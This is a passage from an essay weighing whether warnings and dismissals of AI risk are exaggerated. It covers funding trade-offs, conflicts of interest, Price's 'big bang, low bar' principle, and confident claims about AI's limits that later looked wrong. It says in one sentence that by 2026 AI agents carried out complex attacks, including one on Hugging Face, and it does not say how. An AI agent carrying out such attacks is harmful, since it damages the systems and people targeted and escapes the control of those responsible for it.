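Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to a way of reasoning common among people who worry about extinction. Multiplying even a tiny chance of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future gives a result far larger than any harm to people alive today. They argue that anyone who reasons this way can't treat discrimination or a violation of human rights as comparably important. They also point to funding, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research.

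This is a good objection to some arguments about extinction, but others don't depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Someone who cared only about the present would still have reason to take that risk seriously if they thought 1% was realistic. Müller and Spielkamp doubt that anyone can estimate such a probability, which is a stronger objection than the one about multiplication.

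Price argues that society can deal with present and future risks together, as do Swoboda and colleagues, who cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. Hoes and Gilardi found no large distraction effect among individual readers either. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) studied eight World Health Organization reports on future trends from 2021 to 2024 and found that dramatic accounts of superhuman or catastrophic AI were rare. These accounts appeared only in the introductions, where they helped to justify the urgency of the exercise, while the rest of the reports dealt with practical problems such as bias and poor data.

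The point about money is harder to answer, because a dollar spent on preventing extinction can't also pay for an investigation of biased hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some trade-offs are likely. But to show that work on present harms lost funding, critics would need evidence that the same donors would otherwise have paid for it.

Many of the people in this argument have an interest in its outcome. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which pays creators to warn about AI. Price helped found a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk. AlgorithmWatch works on current harms, so it would benefit if funders moved money toward that work.

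#### From useful to exaggerated

Even if all four premises were true, they would show that warnings are useful to AI companies, not that the warnings are exaggerated. Smoke alarm companies profit from fear of fire, though the danger of fire is real. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms". To show that there is a panic about AI, they would have to say how large the harms are, including those that haven't happened yet.

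Their more useful point is that the word "AI" covers many different technologies. Protesters' posters feature killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water that chatbots use, and laws define AI in many different ways. A statement that is true of one technology may be false of another. If someone says "AI is dangerous" and means face recognition, an audience thinking of superintelligence may come away with an exaggerated belief that the speaker never expressed.

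### When dismissal is exaggerated

People who dismiss AI risk can exaggerate too. Telling the public that AI poses no serious danger, when the evidence doesn't support such confidence, fits Intemann's definition of hype because it exaggerates the technology's safety, which is a benefit. Someone who also claims that AI will never do anything useful is exaggerating its limits, which is closer to alarmism.

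Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously, a principle known as "big bang, low bar". Dismissing an enormous possible harm therefore requires especially strong evidence, and Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger of extinction from AI should be at least that sure it won't happen, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* could have been when they called such concerns "fearmongering".

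One objection is that anybody could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that many leading scientists take this risk seriously and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny. But the principle doesn't determine how much to spend on the risk or which precautions to take. As Sunstein pointed out, precautions can do harm too, which is why the formula above includes the harm from a false alarm. And creators aren't justified in presenting a danger as certain just because the bar for taking it seriously is low.

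Claims about what AI can't do are easier to test than claims about extinction, and several that were made confidently now look wrong. In March 2023, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in *The New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs were "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". In September 2026, OpenAI's agents made a breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about what the equations of fluid motion do and don't allow. Chomsky and his colleagues also had a narrower point, that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. Researchers tested this in 2024 and found that a small language model learned impossible languages less well than English.

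In February 2024, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning". That September, some of the same researchers reported that a new OpenAI model had solved about 98% of their standard block-stacking problems. By 2026, agents were carrying out attacks as complicated as the one on Hugging Face, and someone who remembered only "AI can't plan" would have been badly unprepared for them. A narrow version of the original claim may still be true, because it was about models that only predict the next word, while the later systems had additional training in reasoning and often used other software.

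Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in the abstract of a 2025 paper that AGI lacked "technical feasibility", but wrote more cautiously in the introduction that its feasibility is controversial. Someone who read only the abstract would have got the stronger claim, just as in the studies of press releases. People still define AGI in different ways, so progress since then doesn't prove that it has arrived. But Belsunces Gonçalves also says that AGI has no clear definition, which makes it hard to see how anyone could know that it is infeasible.

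Sceptics have done better on other subjects. Mass unemployment had not occurred by November 2026, so people who doubted that AI would quickly cause it have been right so far, even if some of them were wrong about what AI would be able to do.

Calling a whole movement, company or person a source of hype therefore makes little sense. Even one post can contain claims that need to be judged separately. Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he wrote about their private fears, but that doesn't show whether his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade was hype. The warning was hype only if it went beyond the evidence available in September 2026, whether or not it benefited AI companies.
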